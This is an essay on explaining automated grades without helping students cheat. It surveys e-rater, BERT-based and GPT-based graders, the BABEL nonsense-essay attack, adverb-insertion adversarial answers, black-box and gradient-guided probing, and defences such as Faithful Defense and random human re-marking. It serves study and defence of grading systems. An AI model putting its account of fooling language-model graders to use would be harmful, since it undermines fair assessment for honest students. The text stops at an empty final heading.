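# Explaining Automated Grades Without Helping Students Cheat the Grader

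## How machines grade written answers and what can be disclosed about a grade

In automated grading, a computer model assigns a score or verdict to a student's written answer. The model is called a grader, and a person who does the same work is a human marker. Schools, universities and testing companies use graders because marking by hand takes a long time, while a computer returns results in seconds, as often as the student asks. A student who gets a disappointing grade will want to know why, to learn from it or to contest it. But explaining how the grader decides grades may also show students how to get a higher one without writing a better answer, which is called gaming. How serious that problem is depends on the type of grader and exactly what the student sees.

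### Three kinds of grader

The oldest kind of automated grader scores essays on features that people chose in advance. For example, the developers of e-rater, the engine of the American testing organisation ETS, pick measurable properties of a text, and a statistical procedure weights them so that the total comes close to the scores human markers gave a set of training essays. ETS's *e-rater Scoring Engine* lists vocabulary measures, the proportion of grammar and usage errors, organisation and idiomatic phrasing among these properties. ETS says that e-rater "doesn't have the ability to read" and recommends it for essays where the quality of the writing counts and the correctness of the claims does not.

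For short factual answers, where correctness is what matters, developers usually start with a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, such as Google's BERT or T5. They train it further on answers that human markers have graded. The network receives the student's answer and a reference answer, which is a correct solution supplied by the teacher, and outputs a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect". In *Cheating Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Filighera, Ochs and colleagues (2022) explain that most systems of this type treat grading as judging whether the student's words mean the same as the reference answer (similarity) or imply it (entailment). Training determines which properties of the answer count by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers inside it, so nobody writes those properties down.

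The newest kind of automated grader needs no training on marked answers. A teacher gives a general language model such as GPT-5 the question, the answer and a rubric (the written criteria that an answer must meet to earn each mark) and asks for a grade. According to *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), this is the most common way language models are brought into marking. Results vary. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) reports a concordance of 0.81 between GPT-5's marks and a human marker's, where 1 would mean identical marks. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) tested models with openly available weights on school essays. It measured agreement with human markers by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements most. None of the models reached 0.70, the usual threshold for operational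 use.

The same grader can be used for practice or for high-stakes assessment. In practice work, a wrong grade does little harm, and the tool's main purpose is to give generous feedback. *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) describes one such tool, Markly, from Singapore's education ministry, which helps teachers give detailed comments on school essays. In a high-stakes assessment, the result determines something important to the student, such as a pass, a place or a licence. One example is TOEFL, an English test that universities use in admissions. ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026) explains that ETS's own AI engine has scored the written and spoken responses since the test was revised in January 2026. Human raters take over when the engine's confidence is low. *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna and colleagues, 2025)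 reports a correlation of 0.86 between engine and human ratings for writing, slightly above the 0.85 between two humans.

### How graders pick up unreliable features

A grader can agree closely with human markers for the wrong reasons. During training, the network predicts a mark, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the human mark and adjusts the network's weights so that the next prediction comes closer. Morley and Walland (2025), in *The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking*, liken the weights to dials that the algorithm turns by itself. This procedure does not distinguish reasons for a good mark from properties that merely tend to accompany one. If correct answers in the training data contain more punctuation, counting punctuation reduces the error, so the trained grader will do something similar. Such a property is an unreliable feature, meaning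 that it accompanied good marks in the training data but is not part of what the assessment tests.

Length is the classic example of a shortcut. Early e-rater scores differed very little from what essay length alone would have given, as *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) recounts, and ETS deliberately weakened the connection in the second version. Human marks are still strongly related to length. In the essay study above, after the researchers used a few dozen human-scored essays to put every score on the human scale, length alone agreed with the human markers better than any of the language models did. Length does carry some information about knowledge, since students who know more tend to write more. The 2026 study of spoken English therefore proposes that a grader relies on a shortcut when its scores correlate more strongly with the feature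 than human scores do.

Short science answers have their own unreliable features. In *Automatic Short Answer Grading Using Neural Models*, Filighera (2023) counted words in the training portion of SciEntsBank, a collection of American schoolchildren's answers that researchers have used for years to build and compare graders. Correct answers averaged 13.4 words and incorrect ones 11.7. Correct answers also had more adjectives (1.1 against 0.8 per answer) and slightly more adverbs (0.6 against 0.5). A human marker would never notice these small differences.

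A SciEntsBank question asks why the root grows first when a seed germinates. The reference answer is that the root can then take up water for the plant. One child wrote, "The root grew because it needs to help the plant stand up." Roots do hold plants up, but that is not why they grow first, and the grader that Filighera and colleagues tested rightly returned "incorrect". When they added a single adverb of time before "needs", the grader returned "correct", though the answer still didn't mention water. An answer changed in a way that raises its score without making it better is called an adversarial answer. By inserting such words, the researchers cut their graders' accuracy by 8 to 22 percentage points.

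The same question also produced errors in both directions when Filighera asked university students to look for mistakes in a BERT-based grader. The grader rejected "Because the seed needs liquid", a fair but brief answer, and accepted one that said the plant didn't need water. It seems to have relied on the words "plant" and "water", regardless of what the answer said about them.

### One answer at each level of disclosure

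The child's answer, with and without the adverb, makes it possible to compare what a school or an exam board might disclose.

An automated grader can disclose as little as the mark. A child who sees only "Incorrect" learns that something is wrong, but not whether the problem is the biology, the wording or the grader. A child who submitted both versions of the answer would learn a little more, because they differ by one word and receive different marks.

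A rubric line adds the standard, such as "one mark for saying that the root takes up water." This is probably the most useful thing to tell this child, because it names the missing idea. It also reveals nothing about the grader's defects, since it states what the grader should reward, which may have little to do with what its weights actually reward. Comparing the altered answer with the same line would show that the grade was a mistake. ETS discloses somewhat more for TOEFL. Besides the scoring guides, the technical manual gives examples of the features behind the speaking scores, including speaking rate and the number of pauses.

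A written reason applies the criterion to the particular answer: the child explained how roots support a plant, but the question was why the root comes first. This is a local explanation, an account of why one answer got its grade. A language model will write such a reason for any grade, whether or not it is true of the grader. A plausible explanation of the altered answer's grade would praise the child's understanding of roots, but a faithful one, which states what determined the grade, would have to mention the adverb.

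Word-by-word importance scores come closer to the grader's actual behaviour. Two methods are in wide use.

LIME makes many copies of the answer with words deleted and records how the grader's confidence changes, as *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to copies close to the original. Each word's score is its coefficient in that formula.

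SHAP divides the grader's output among the words in the answer. Each word's share is its average effect on the output when it is added to the possible combinations of the other words. Lloyd Shapley devised this rule in game theory to divide a coalition's gains among its members.

For the child's original sentence, either method might show "stand up" weighing against the answer, which would be a helpful hint. For the altered sentence, the adverb would very likely stand out, since deleting it restores the version that the grader rejects. The scores would therefore reveal the grader's flaw to both the examiner and the student. Morley and Walland point out that such scores do not show how words worked in combination, and LIME can give different scores for the same text between runs. One response is to score longer units. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026), which deals with a grader of teaching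 quality, applies SHAP to whole sentences and tests the scores by deleting text to see whether the grade changes.

A counterfactual explanation shows the student a similar answer that would have got a different grade. For the seed question, a good one would replace "stand up" with "take up water". But the sentence with the added adverb also fits the definition, and it is closer to the original. A program that searches for the smallest change that flips the grade has no basis for choosing the one that corrects the biology. Filighera tested this kind of feedback on answers from a university course in communication networks, using several programs that rewrote students' answers until the grader accepted them. An expert judged that 103 of the 106 successful rewrites had only fooled the grader, and in two of the other three the program had produced the reference answer. A student who received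 these suggestions would mostly have learned how to cheat. A better grader might do considerably better, since this one was a BERT model that was right about 77% of the time even on familiar questions, and more than half of the rewrites came from a single method.

A system can also disclose the grader's confidence, the probability it assigns to its verdict. Filighera found that confidence was between 0.8 and 1 for most test answers. For incorrect answers that an added word could flip, it was mostly between 0.45 and 0.65 before the word was added. A child who saw "incorrect, 0.5" would know that the answer was borderline, but not what it lacked. Over several attempts the number becomes more informative, because it shows whether each change helped even when the verdict stays the same. This applies to probabilities that the grader calculates. If a general language model instead writes a confidence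 figure as part of its response, that figure may be worthless. The study of undergraduate marking collected such figures, found them uninformative and left them out of its analysis.

Only the third kind of grader has a grading prompt, the text that tells the language model how to mark. For the seed question, it would probably contain the rubric, perhaps the reference answer, and house rules such as how to treat a vague or partly correct response. The child could read the prompt to learn what the model had been told to do and check those instructions for unfairness. The prompt would not show that an adverb can change the result, because nobody wrote that into it. The trained grader's closest equivalent is the reference answer, and publishing that spoils the question for the next class.

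The last thing that can be disclosed is the model's weights. They contain everything that determines the grade, but a child could not understand them, because a large language model has billions of weights and, as Morley and Walland note, no single artificial neuron stands for a concept such as photosynthesis. The weights are useful to someone who can run the model.

### Inside and outside access

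Security researchers classify ways of studying a model by what the investigator can access. With outside, or black-box, access, a person can only submit answers and see what comes back. Each submission is called a query. Inside, or white-box, access means knowing the model's weights or gradients. Filighera and colleagues expect students to have neither the weights nor the probabilities. They do assume that a student can get verdicts from the grader before the exam, for instance because the same model marks the semester's exercises. This is realistic because unlimited feedback is one of the main attractions of automated grading.

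Inside access is so much more powerful because it reveals the gradient. A neural grader turns each word of an answer into a set of numbers and calculates the probability of "correct" from all of them. The gradient lists how fast that probability rises or falls as each number changes slightly while the rest stay fixed. In symbols, if *p* is the probability of "correct" and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the numbers that represent the words, the gradient is the list ∂*p*/∂*x*₁, …, ∂*p*/∂*x*ₙ. It shows which words matter most to the grade, because a slight change to a word affects the probability most where the gradient's values for that word are furthest from zero.

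An investigator with outside access has to find those words by trial. The child's sentence has twelve words, so deleting each one separately takes twelve queries. If the grader returns only verdicts, most of those queries will return "incorrect" again, and the investigator will learn nothing from them. An investigator with the weights can cover every word with one gradient calculation. A gradient describes tiny changes, and swapping one word for another is a large change, so the investigator still has to test the candidates but knows where to start. Teachers could use the same calculation. One of Filighera's feedback programs used gradients to find the words that counted against an answer and then rewrote them.

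Filighera and colleagues end their study with advice for educators, including an item headed "Balance Transparency and Exposure of Vulnerabilities". They argue that students must understand a grade to accept it and learn from it, and that showing them how the model makes decisions is a powerful way to help them understand. Doing so may also reveal unreliable features, and access to the model's inner workings allows stronger and more efficient attacks, so one can argue that keeping grading models secret is sensible. They suggest limiting how often a student can get feedback, to a rate that suits a person but slows down an automatic search. They do not say how much a school should disclose. Filighera's thesis, a year later, changes the heading to "Beware of disclosing a grading model's vulnerabilities". It adds that students who see the unreliable features may lose trust in a grader whose grades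 are mostly sound, and that attackers who know the model's inner workings might reduce its performance "to uselessness".

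## The arguments for secrecy and for openness

One simple response to Filighera's warning is to give students their marks and hide everything else about the grader. Under full secrecy, a school or exam board withholds the weights, the training data, the list of features and any grading prompt. Under full openness, it publishes all of these, so anyone can run the grader at home. The large testing organisations fall between the two, and their guidance leans towards disclosure. The most explicit arguments for secrecy come from researchers who attack graders to find out how weak they are.

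### The case for secrecy

Hiding a model takes little effort and denies attackers their best tool, the gradient. Filighera, Steuer and Rensing (2020), in *Fooling it*, expect schools to keep grading models and their training data secret, and call this "an easy first line of defense". A student who had the weights could search at home for months for answers that fool the grader without anyone noticing, whereas a student without them has to submit one answer after another, and the school can see who sent in forty versions of the same sentence.

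The best reply to the argument for secrecy comes from the same researchers. In their course, students who saw only the grader's verdicts still fooled it, and a school cannot hide verdicts if it uses the grader for exercises or allows retakes. The researchers call secrecy a first line of defence, but their study gives no reason to think it would be enough.

A second argument for secrecy is that a single automated grader may mark every script in the country, so a trick that works on it works for everyone who hears of it. A human marker who favours long answers affects only one pile of scripts, and the next marker may have a different weakness. Filighera and colleagues give the example of trigger phrases, which push a grader towards "correct" whatever the rest of the answer says. Finding these phrases takes skill and time, but if a board published its grader's weights, a few capable people could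 find them and thousands of students could memorise them.

Secrecy does not stop students from sharing what they learn about a grader. Filighera, Steuer and Rensing expect them to pool this knowledge over the years, as they already do with exam questions. A popular trick is easier to notice, however, and Filighera and colleagues point out that human markers quickly recognise a nonsense phrase as an attempt to cheat. The adjectives and adverbs in their own attack were subtler. They made answers sound less natural but did not make human markers significantly more suspicious.

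The argument from silence is harder to answer. A student who gets too low a mark has a reason to complain, and a teacher can then correct it. Filighera and colleagues observe that students have no such reason when the mark is too high, even if they notice the mistake. Complaints therefore leave inflated marks uncorrected, and these are the errors that attackers produce. If openness led to more adversarial answers, teachers would not learn of it from complaints, the usual way of discovering errors.

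A board can also have people re-mark a sample of answers without waiting for complaints. In Marketplace's *Automated test grading has moved way past Scantron bubble sheets* (2020), Oranje, a test maker's representative, says that people check 5% or 10% of answers, depending on the exam, and that the company looks into every discrepancy. People with no grade at stake also report errors that favour students.

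Finally, undetected cheating hurts students who did nothing wrong. Filighera and colleagues cite large reviews in which around 70% to 86% of students cheated on an exam or assignment at some point in college, and they note that many incidents go undetected. On this view, publishing a flaw does damage even if nobody uses it, because a university that knows a grader can be fooled, but cannot tell who fooled it, has to doubt every result, even those of honest students.

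Secrecy also produces doubt, which weakens this argument. Willms and Padó (2022), in *A Transformer for SAG*, say that schools have been slow to adopt graders of short answers partly because students and teachers cannot know how far to trust them. They attacked one such model to find out. It usually rejected answers from which they had removed important words or grammatical structure, but it had learned that longer answers tend to be correct. A university that knows these results can better judge how far to trust the model. The harm to honest students is real, but it favours secrecy only if secrecy reduces cheating, because merely hiding the cheating would not make honest results worth any more.

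### What testing organisations publish and withhold

ETS has published a good deal about e-rater. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), two of whom worked at ETS, list all twelve of e-rater's scoring features in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They add that the data and the exact way ETS computes the features are proprietary, so it would be "virtually impossible" for anyone outside ETS to reproduce their exact results.

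Test takers got much less information than researchers did. At the time, ETS used e-rater alongside human raters to score essays on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for admission to graduate school. On its web page, ETS told applicants that the program identifies "essay features related to writing proficiency", but it did not say what those features were. Researchers could look them up in a journal.

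ETS's current principles, set out in *Responsible AI for Measurement and Learning* (Johnson, 2025), go further. Johnson writes that developers should tell all stakeholders which AI model they use, what the training data are like, how well the system performs and what assumptions lie behind it. Johnson does not list weights among the details to disclose. Johnson also asks that explanations be accurate, or faithful. An explanation is inaccurate if it tells students that the system scores keywords but leaves out that it also counts spelling, grammar and length. In the chapter on security, Johnson treats test questions as something to protect from intruders, and asks developers to safeguard training data to protect test takers' privacy. Privacy would be a reason to withhold the data even if the grader had no flaws.

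ACT's guidance is similar. *Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring* (Wood, Yao and colleagues, 2021) draws ten standards from sixteen sources, including guidelines from professional bodies and reports on large testing programmes. Under the second standard, testing companies should describe their engines openly enough for stakeholders to understand how they work and whether they measure the right thing. Where possible, they should document how they collected the training answers, how people scored them, how they trained the engine, how accurate the scores are, and how human and automated scoring work together.

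A 2010 paper from ETS, Pearson and the College Board warns against basing scores mainly on word count, because students might then write as many words as they can at the expense of better qualities. The paper apparently assumes that students will learn what a scoring engine rewards, and it proposes rewarding something else.

The testing profession's 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* asks developers to document the theoretical and empirical basis of any scoring algorithm for complex responses. It does not settle how much of this documentation the public should see. *Testing Standards*, a page from NCME, one of the three organisations behind the 2014 *Standards*, acknowledges a tension between proprietary algorithms and users' need to evaluate tools such as automated essay scoring.

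These organisations are more guarded about letting critics test their engines. In 2012 a *New York Times* reporter asked Pearson to give Les Perelman, a critic of automated scoring, access to its Intelligent Essay Assessor. Pearson's Peter Foltz refused, because Perelman wanted "to show why it doesn't work". ETS had let Perelman use e-rater but, according to his *BABEL Generator*, later allowed access only if it could review any resulting publication and have its name removed.

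### Perelman's nonsense essays and e-rater

Perelman directed writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for many years and had already tried to fool scoring engines with his own essays. Defenders of the engines replied that an expert writer could fool them but a student could not. He decided to test that claim with another computer, which was less intelligent than any student.

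In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang of MIT and Milo Beckman of Harvard, wrote the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. Given one to three keywords, the program produces a meaningless essay with long, rare words and tidy-looking sentences. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, says the team based the design largely on ETS's published description of e-rater's second version and needed only four weeks, meeting once a week. All four grading engines the team could access gave the essays high scores.

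The weakness they exploited has existed since automated grading began. Ellis Page, who pioneered essay scoring by computer in the 1960s, distinguished between the qualities a marker cares about and measurable stand-ins for them. For example, the share of words that are not on a list of common ones is a stand-in for good word choice. Perelman compares stand-ins to the books in a private library, which usually show that the owner reads, although an interior decorator can also buy books by the foot to fill a room.

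To test e-rater, he paid to use a practice website where the engine scored GRE essays from 1 to 6. Of 38 nonsense essays, sixteen received a 6, eighteen a 5 and four a 4. The four that received a 4 were all shorter than 540 words, while fourteen of the sixteen that received a 6 had between 950 and 999. The website also returned comments, including one that praised the writer for "a clear and insightful position on the issue", an explanation unrelated to what determined the grade.

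Perelman's team found a serious defect in e-rater using a published description and paid access for a few essays, without inside knowledge of the engine. Their results do not show that anyone could have got into graduate school with nonsense, because e-rater scored alone on the practice site. In the real GRE, a human rater also read each essay, and a second human replaced the machine if the two scores disagreed. Students also cannot run BABEL in a test centre.

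To investigate the defect, Cahill and colleagues at ETS generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 questions from five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and flagged none. The 2016 version gave lower scores on three of the tasks, but the researchers concede that the scores were still much higher than the essays deserved.

They also explain why. The BABEL essays' vocabulary values were so extreme that they did not overlap with those of genuine essays, but e-rater's formula did not check whether a value was plausible for a human writer.

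The same extreme values made the essays easy to catch. Cahill and colleagues used e-rater's own features to train a second program, which separated BABEL essays from genuine ones without error on 41,260 test essays. They then ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams. It flagged 90, according to the counts for the five tasks (the summary gives 76, the figure for one task). Human raters had given 89 of these a score of 1 or lower or judged them impossible to score. In a high-stakes exam, an essay flagged this way goes to a human. ETS later patented the method, so the principle of the detector is also public (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2023).

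Perelman calls the detector a solution to a problem that does not exist, since no student could have used BABEL in an exam. But students can write longer essays and memorise impressive words, and he is almost certain that the detector would miss this. A commentary from NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, complains that ETS set out to catch the people pointing out its failure when it should have been improving the scoring.

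That is somewhat unfair, because Cahill and colleagues also tested a measure of whether the words in an essay belong together. It averages how closely related in meaning each pair of content words is. BABEL essays scored lower on this measure than genuine ones on all five tasks, although the two groups overlapped considerably on a task that asked for a summary of two sources. The researchers also admit that an essay with only some nonsense would be harder to identify.

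It is less clear whether such an essay would get a higher score. In an earlier ETS experiment, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and between 80% and 90% of the scores did not change. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. Neither experiment tested the most likely case, in which an ordinary student has practised inflating an ordinary essay.

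### The case for openness

Supporters of openness argue that a student who gets a bad grade without reasons does not know what to improve or whether to appeal. The GRE page, as Perelman quotes it, told applicants that scoring emphasised critical thinking and analytical writing more than grammar and mechanics. Yet e-rater supplied half of the final score when it agreed with the human rater, and in Perelman's view it could not detect critical thinking. An applicant who believed the page would have prepared only for the human rater. Johnson's demand for accurate explanations would rule out such a description today.

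A defender of secrecy can accept all this and still keep the weights private. To improve, a student needs to know what good writing is, and the discovery that a grader likes long paragraphs teaches the wrong lesson. To appeal, a student needs a person who will read the essay again, and that person can do so without knowing anything about the model. So the argument supports giving reasons, but it does not show that the whole grader must be public. (Some students also have a legal right to reasons.)

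The argument for openness is stronger for defects that no individual can see. ETS's own researchers found that e-rater scored the GRE essays of test takers from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human raters did, and scored those of African American test takers lower. No student could have discovered this from a single grade, because it required comparing human and machine scores for many people, sorted by group. Publishing such results, or giving independent researchers the data, would not help anyone cheat on an answer.

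The next argument is that some people learn how a secret grader works before others do. Its developers already know, and former developers may go to work for someone else. Companies that prepare students for tests can pay people to study the scoring. Perelman maintains that these companies already know which features e-rater rewards and train their customers to supply them, while poorer students believe the official page and work on their critical thinking. If Perelman is right, secrecy limits gaming to those who can pay rather than preventing it.

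He offers no direct evidence of what the companies know. The closest is a suggestion by ETS's researchers that the high machine scores from mainland China might be due to coaching schools where students memorise long passages. A human rater may notice that a memorised passage does not quite fit the question, whereas e-rater would reward its good grammar and structure. The researchers offered this only as a possible explanation, and students might memorise passages for human raters too. There is better evidence that people notice coaching when machines would not. Perelman recalls a case from Brooklyn College, published in 1983, in which readers found a batch of placement essays that all used the same linking words in the same order, paragraph after paragraph.

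Publishing everything would remove the coaches' advantage and make the competition fairer, but the scores would mean less if every applicant learned to inflate an essay. E-rater's features were already in the research literature, so any advantage the coaches had came from reading articles that applicants did not know existed. A plain account on ETS's official page would have reached everyone without weakening security.

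The third argument is that outsiders find faults that owners miss. Cahill and colleagues, who defend e-rater, largely agree. They write that developers "almost certainly will not think of everything" and rely to some extent on the writing community to identify weaknesses. They describe a common pattern in which someone discovers a gaming strategy and the developers then try to block it. Outsiders also have different incentives from the owner. In its synonym experiment, ETS altered a few words in genuine essays and found little, whereas Perelman, who wanted the engine to fail, removed the meaning altogether.

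But owners can invite outsiders to test a model without opening it to everyone. ETS did this in an early study, which Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) summarise in *Stumping e-rater*. ETS asked experts in writing, language technology and other fields to write essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. The experts found it easier to get undeserved high scores than undeserved low ones. Repeating the same paragraphs was enough to get an undeserved high score at the time, though later versions of e-rater flag such essays.

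An invitation of this kind works as long as the owner wants to know what the testers find. Pearson's refusal in 2012 and the conditions that Perelman says ETS set for him suggest that testers chosen by the owner are not always a good substitute for independent ones.

A published description is not always enough for independent testers either. Cahill and colleagues report an experiment in which Higgins and Heilman applied simple gaming strategies to three short-answer graders. Some strategies had large effects, but the effects differed greatly between graders, and nobody could have predicted them from the design alone. Outsiders who want to find faults therefore need to submit answers to the actual grader. This requires giving them access on fair terms, which is much less than full openness.

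### Secret questions and Kerckhoffs's principle

Exam boards already keep live questions secret, and hardly anyone considers this unfair. So why should the grader be different?

Examiners keep questions secret because an exam tests a small part of a syllabus to estimate how well the student knows the rest. If students see the questions beforehand, they can learn those few answers and skip everything else, and the estimate fails even if every question is excellent. A grader, by contrast, needs secrecy because of its flaws. If a mark rose only when an answer got better, a student who knew exactly how the grader worked could use that knowledge only to write a better answer.

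British exam boards publish past papers and mark schemes after the exam, so that students can practise with them and teachers can criticise bad questions, whereas a grader may stay in use, and therefore secret, for years. The comparison with exams therefore supports a more modest arrangement, in which a board hides the current grader and publishes it when it is replaced. This is still risky if the next grader learns from the same marked answers, because it may well pick up the same unreliable features.

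Kerckhoffs's principle, a well-known rule in computer security, states that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The key is a short piece of information that the correspondents can change whenever they want. The principle is the modern form of one of the requirements for military ciphers that the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed in *La cryptographie militaire* in 1883. He wrote that the system itself must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands.

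The principle rests on practical experience. Too many people know a cipher's design for it to stay secret, and replacing the design takes years, while a leaked key can be replaced in minutes. Publishing the design also lets outsiders look for weaknesses before an enemy finds them. Every detail of the Advanced Encryption Standard, which protects much of the world's internet traffic, is public. Its shortest keys have 128 bits, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible keys of that length, far too many to try.

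A grader's weights are the obvious candidate for the key, because the owner can hide them and can change them by retraining the model. But retraining may not change the grader's behaviour, since the new model learns from the same marked answers. Retraining is also slow, because the board has to check the new model against human markers and make sure that this year's grades mean the same as last year's.

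The unreliable features are an even worse key. Nobody chose them, and the owner may not know what they are. They are also easy to guess, since a student who knows nothing about machine learning might well begin by writing more, which worked on e-rater. A student who discovers just one unreliable feature out of twenty can gain marks with it, but someone who guesses half of a good cryptographic key still cannot read the message. Students may also learn a little about how the grader works from each verdict, whereas a good cipher stays secure even when an attacker can encrypt any number of chosen messages and study the results.

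The exam question fits the description much better. The board writes a new one each time, it has to stay secret only until the exam begins, and the board can replace it if it leaks. A board that followed Kerckhoffs could publish its syllabus, its rubric format and even its grader, and keep only the questions secret. This would protect against tricks that depend on the question, such as memorising the words in a particular reference answer, but not against tricks that work on any question, such as writing longer answers or using trigger phrases.

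Random human checks come closest to a key for these cases. The board can announce that people will re-mark 5% of answers without students knowing which ones. It makes a new choice after each exam, so nobody can leak it beforehand. If a student uses a trick on ten answers and the board picks answers independently, the chance that a person sees at least one of them is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 10% of answers re-marked, it is about 65%. The person does not have to suspect cheating, since a wrong answer with a good mark is enough to start an inquiry. Still, most of the answers that used the trick would keep their marks unless the board re-marked the student's whole paper. Such checks protect a grader whose weaknesses are rare or awkward to use, but would probably not protect one that every student can fool.

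Kerckhoffs's principle does not require anyone to publish how a system works. An army can keep its cipher machines secret, provided that its messages would stay secure if an enemy captured one. The equivalent for an exam board is to hide the grader's weights but use the grader only if its results would still be worth having after a leak. Asked about students who game graders with keywords, Oranje similarly said that a system that people can game so easily "needs to be revisited". *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) describes how Pearson addresses gaming in its English test by adding human judgement to the machine's scoring, a safeguard that does not depend on keeping the machine's workings secret.

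### The facts in dispute

Most of this disagreement is about facts, some of which can be tested by experiment. Defenders of secrecy assume that an attacker without the grader's weights does much worse than one who has them. If students can find the same weaknesses from grades alone, secrecy mainly deprives honest people of information. Similarly, the danger of an explanation depends on how much it adds to what a student could have discovered by submitting answers.

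Supporters of openness assume that students understand the reasons they get for their grades and use them to write better answers. But students may ignore or misread the reasons, or learn from published scoring rules mainly how to collect marks. If so, openness benefits students much less than its supporters expect, regardless of the risk of cheating.

Both sides also make assumptions about the graders. If developers can remove most unreliable features, or catch most adversarial answers, a board could publish a great deal with little harm. If every repair leaves other weaknesses that are just as easy to exploit, openness will do considerable harm for as long as a machine alone decides the grade, and secrecy will at best delay students in finding the next trick.

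## The argument for explaining the grade while withholding the model

A board can perhaps explain every grade in terms of the rubric and still withhold the model, because students and attackers want to know different things about a grader. A student wants to know which ideas in the rubric earned marks, which were missing and what a full answer would contain. An attacker is looking for places where the grader departs from the rubric, since those are the only places where a mark can rise without the answer getting better.

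Let *r*(*x*) be the mark that an answer *x* deserves under the rubric, and *g*(*x*) the mark the grader gives it. The student needs the reasons for *r*(*x*), while the attacker is looking for answers where *g*(*x*) is greater than *r*(*x*). The two marks agree for the child who wrote that the root helps the plant stand up, so the board can reply that the answer doesn't mention taking up water, without hinting at the adverb.

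### When the rubric does not explain the grade

The argument has a problem when the grader is wrong. The rubric does not support marking the child's sentence with the added adverb "correct". The board can reveal the flaw, make up a reason or withdraw the grade, but it cannot give an explanation of the existing grade that is both faithful and harmless.

A grader can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. If it looks for the words "plant" and "water", as Filighera's seemed to, and rejects the child's original sentence because "water" is missing, the board's reply correctly describes the problem with the answer but not why the grader rejected it. A reply faithful to the grader would be that a word was missing, and a student could use that to get a mark for writing that the plant doesn't need water.

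A defender of the middle position can answer that a board owes students a justification of the grade, not a description of how the model works. Nobody asks a human marker to report everything they thought while marking. The board can uphold the grade if the rubric supports it, and change it if not, without disclosing the grader's own reasons.

This is a good answer, but it works only if someone other than the grader compares the answer with the rubric. A reason written by a language model is no substitute, because it may not be true. The board would also have to say clearly that it is offering a justification, or students will mistake it for an explanation of how the grader works. And justifying grades one at a time would not reveal unfair differences between groups of test takers.

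Withholding explanations of the grader also doesn't stop students from making their own. LIME needs only the grader's responses to altered copies of an answer, and a patient student can do a rough version of the same analysis by hand. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. They found that attackers can derive explanations from a model's predictions after its owner has switched explanations off, and can also use reports the owner gave to other people. How well the middle position works therefore depends partly on how many answers students can submit and how freely they compare the results.

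### Faithful Defense

The most direct attempt to give faithful reasons without revealing the model comes from lending. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) considers a lender that has to tell applicants why it refused them but doesn't want anyone to copy its model. The paper's method, Faithful Defense, slows model extraction, which is building a working copy of a hidden model from its responses.

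The method applies to models that consist of readable rules. Each rule is a list of conditions, and the lender refuses anyone who meets every condition of at least one rule. Suppose one rule is "income below 5,000". If the lender gave a refused applicant this rule, the applicant would know that the lender refuses everyone with an income below 5,000. Faithful Defense adds conditions that happen to be true of the applicant, for example "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under". Anyone who reads this explanation learns only that the lender refuses applicants who meet both conditions.

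Zhong and colleagues count an explanation *E* as faithful if it contains every condition of some rule *R* that the applicant meets (*R* ⊆ *E*). It may include extra conditions and need not mention other rules that also apply. They defend this definition by noting that the lender could have split its rule in two, one for people aged 20 or under and one for everyone older, without changing any decision. The longer explanation would then be one of the model's own rules.

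The method adds conditions, up to a fixed number, so that as few people as possible in the lender's training data fit the whole explanation. This is a maximum coverage problem, which asks for a limited number of sets that together cover as many items as possible. Here each set contains the people whom one condition removes. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A simple algorithm repeatedly adds the condition that removes the most remaining people. It always removes at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) as many people as the best possible choice, and it usually took less than a tenth of a second. The researchers also tried a solver that looks for the best choice, with and without adding random conditions when it used fewer than the limit. If an old explanation already fits a new applicant, the method reuses it to avoid revealing anything further.

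They tested the method on three sets of credit records, with 10,459, 1,000 and 480 people. Simulated attackers could each make 2,000 applications, after which they trained a copy of the model on the replies. They had three ways of choosing applications:

- at random, outside the area that earlier explanations covered;
- with an active-learning algorithm, which looks for the most informative applications;
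- by changing one value of an earlier application so that it fell just outside the explanation, starting with the features that explanations had mentioned most often.

The attackers received one of six kinds of explanation: the three versions of Faithful Defense, the bare rule, the rule with randomly added conditions, or a LIME explanation. With up to three added conditions, Faithful Defense's explanations covered a smaller share of the refused people in the test data than the bare rule or the random additions did, and so revealed less by that measure. This held on every dataset and against every attacker. The attackers' copies of the model were also usually worse on the two larger datasets. In some runs they were about as bad as copies made with no explanations. The advantage was less clear on the smallest dataset.

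When the LIME explanations were applied as rules to new people, they wrongly covered 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33% of those whom the model would have accepted. The figure was zero for all the other methods by definition, because anyone who meets every condition in *E* also meets every condition in *R*. However, an attacker can copy a faithful explanation straight into the new model. For this reason, LIME sometimes protected the model slightly better after about 1,000 applications against the attacker that changed one value at a time.

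Schools would face two obstacles in using this method. First, a neural grader has no list of rules to draw on. Zhong and colleagues show how to convert models that add up a separate score for each feature, which is roughly how e-rater works, but that doesn't help with BERT or GPT-5. Second, the method protects against copying the grader, but a student who wants a better mark needs to find only one flaw in it.

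### A narrowed reason for the seed question

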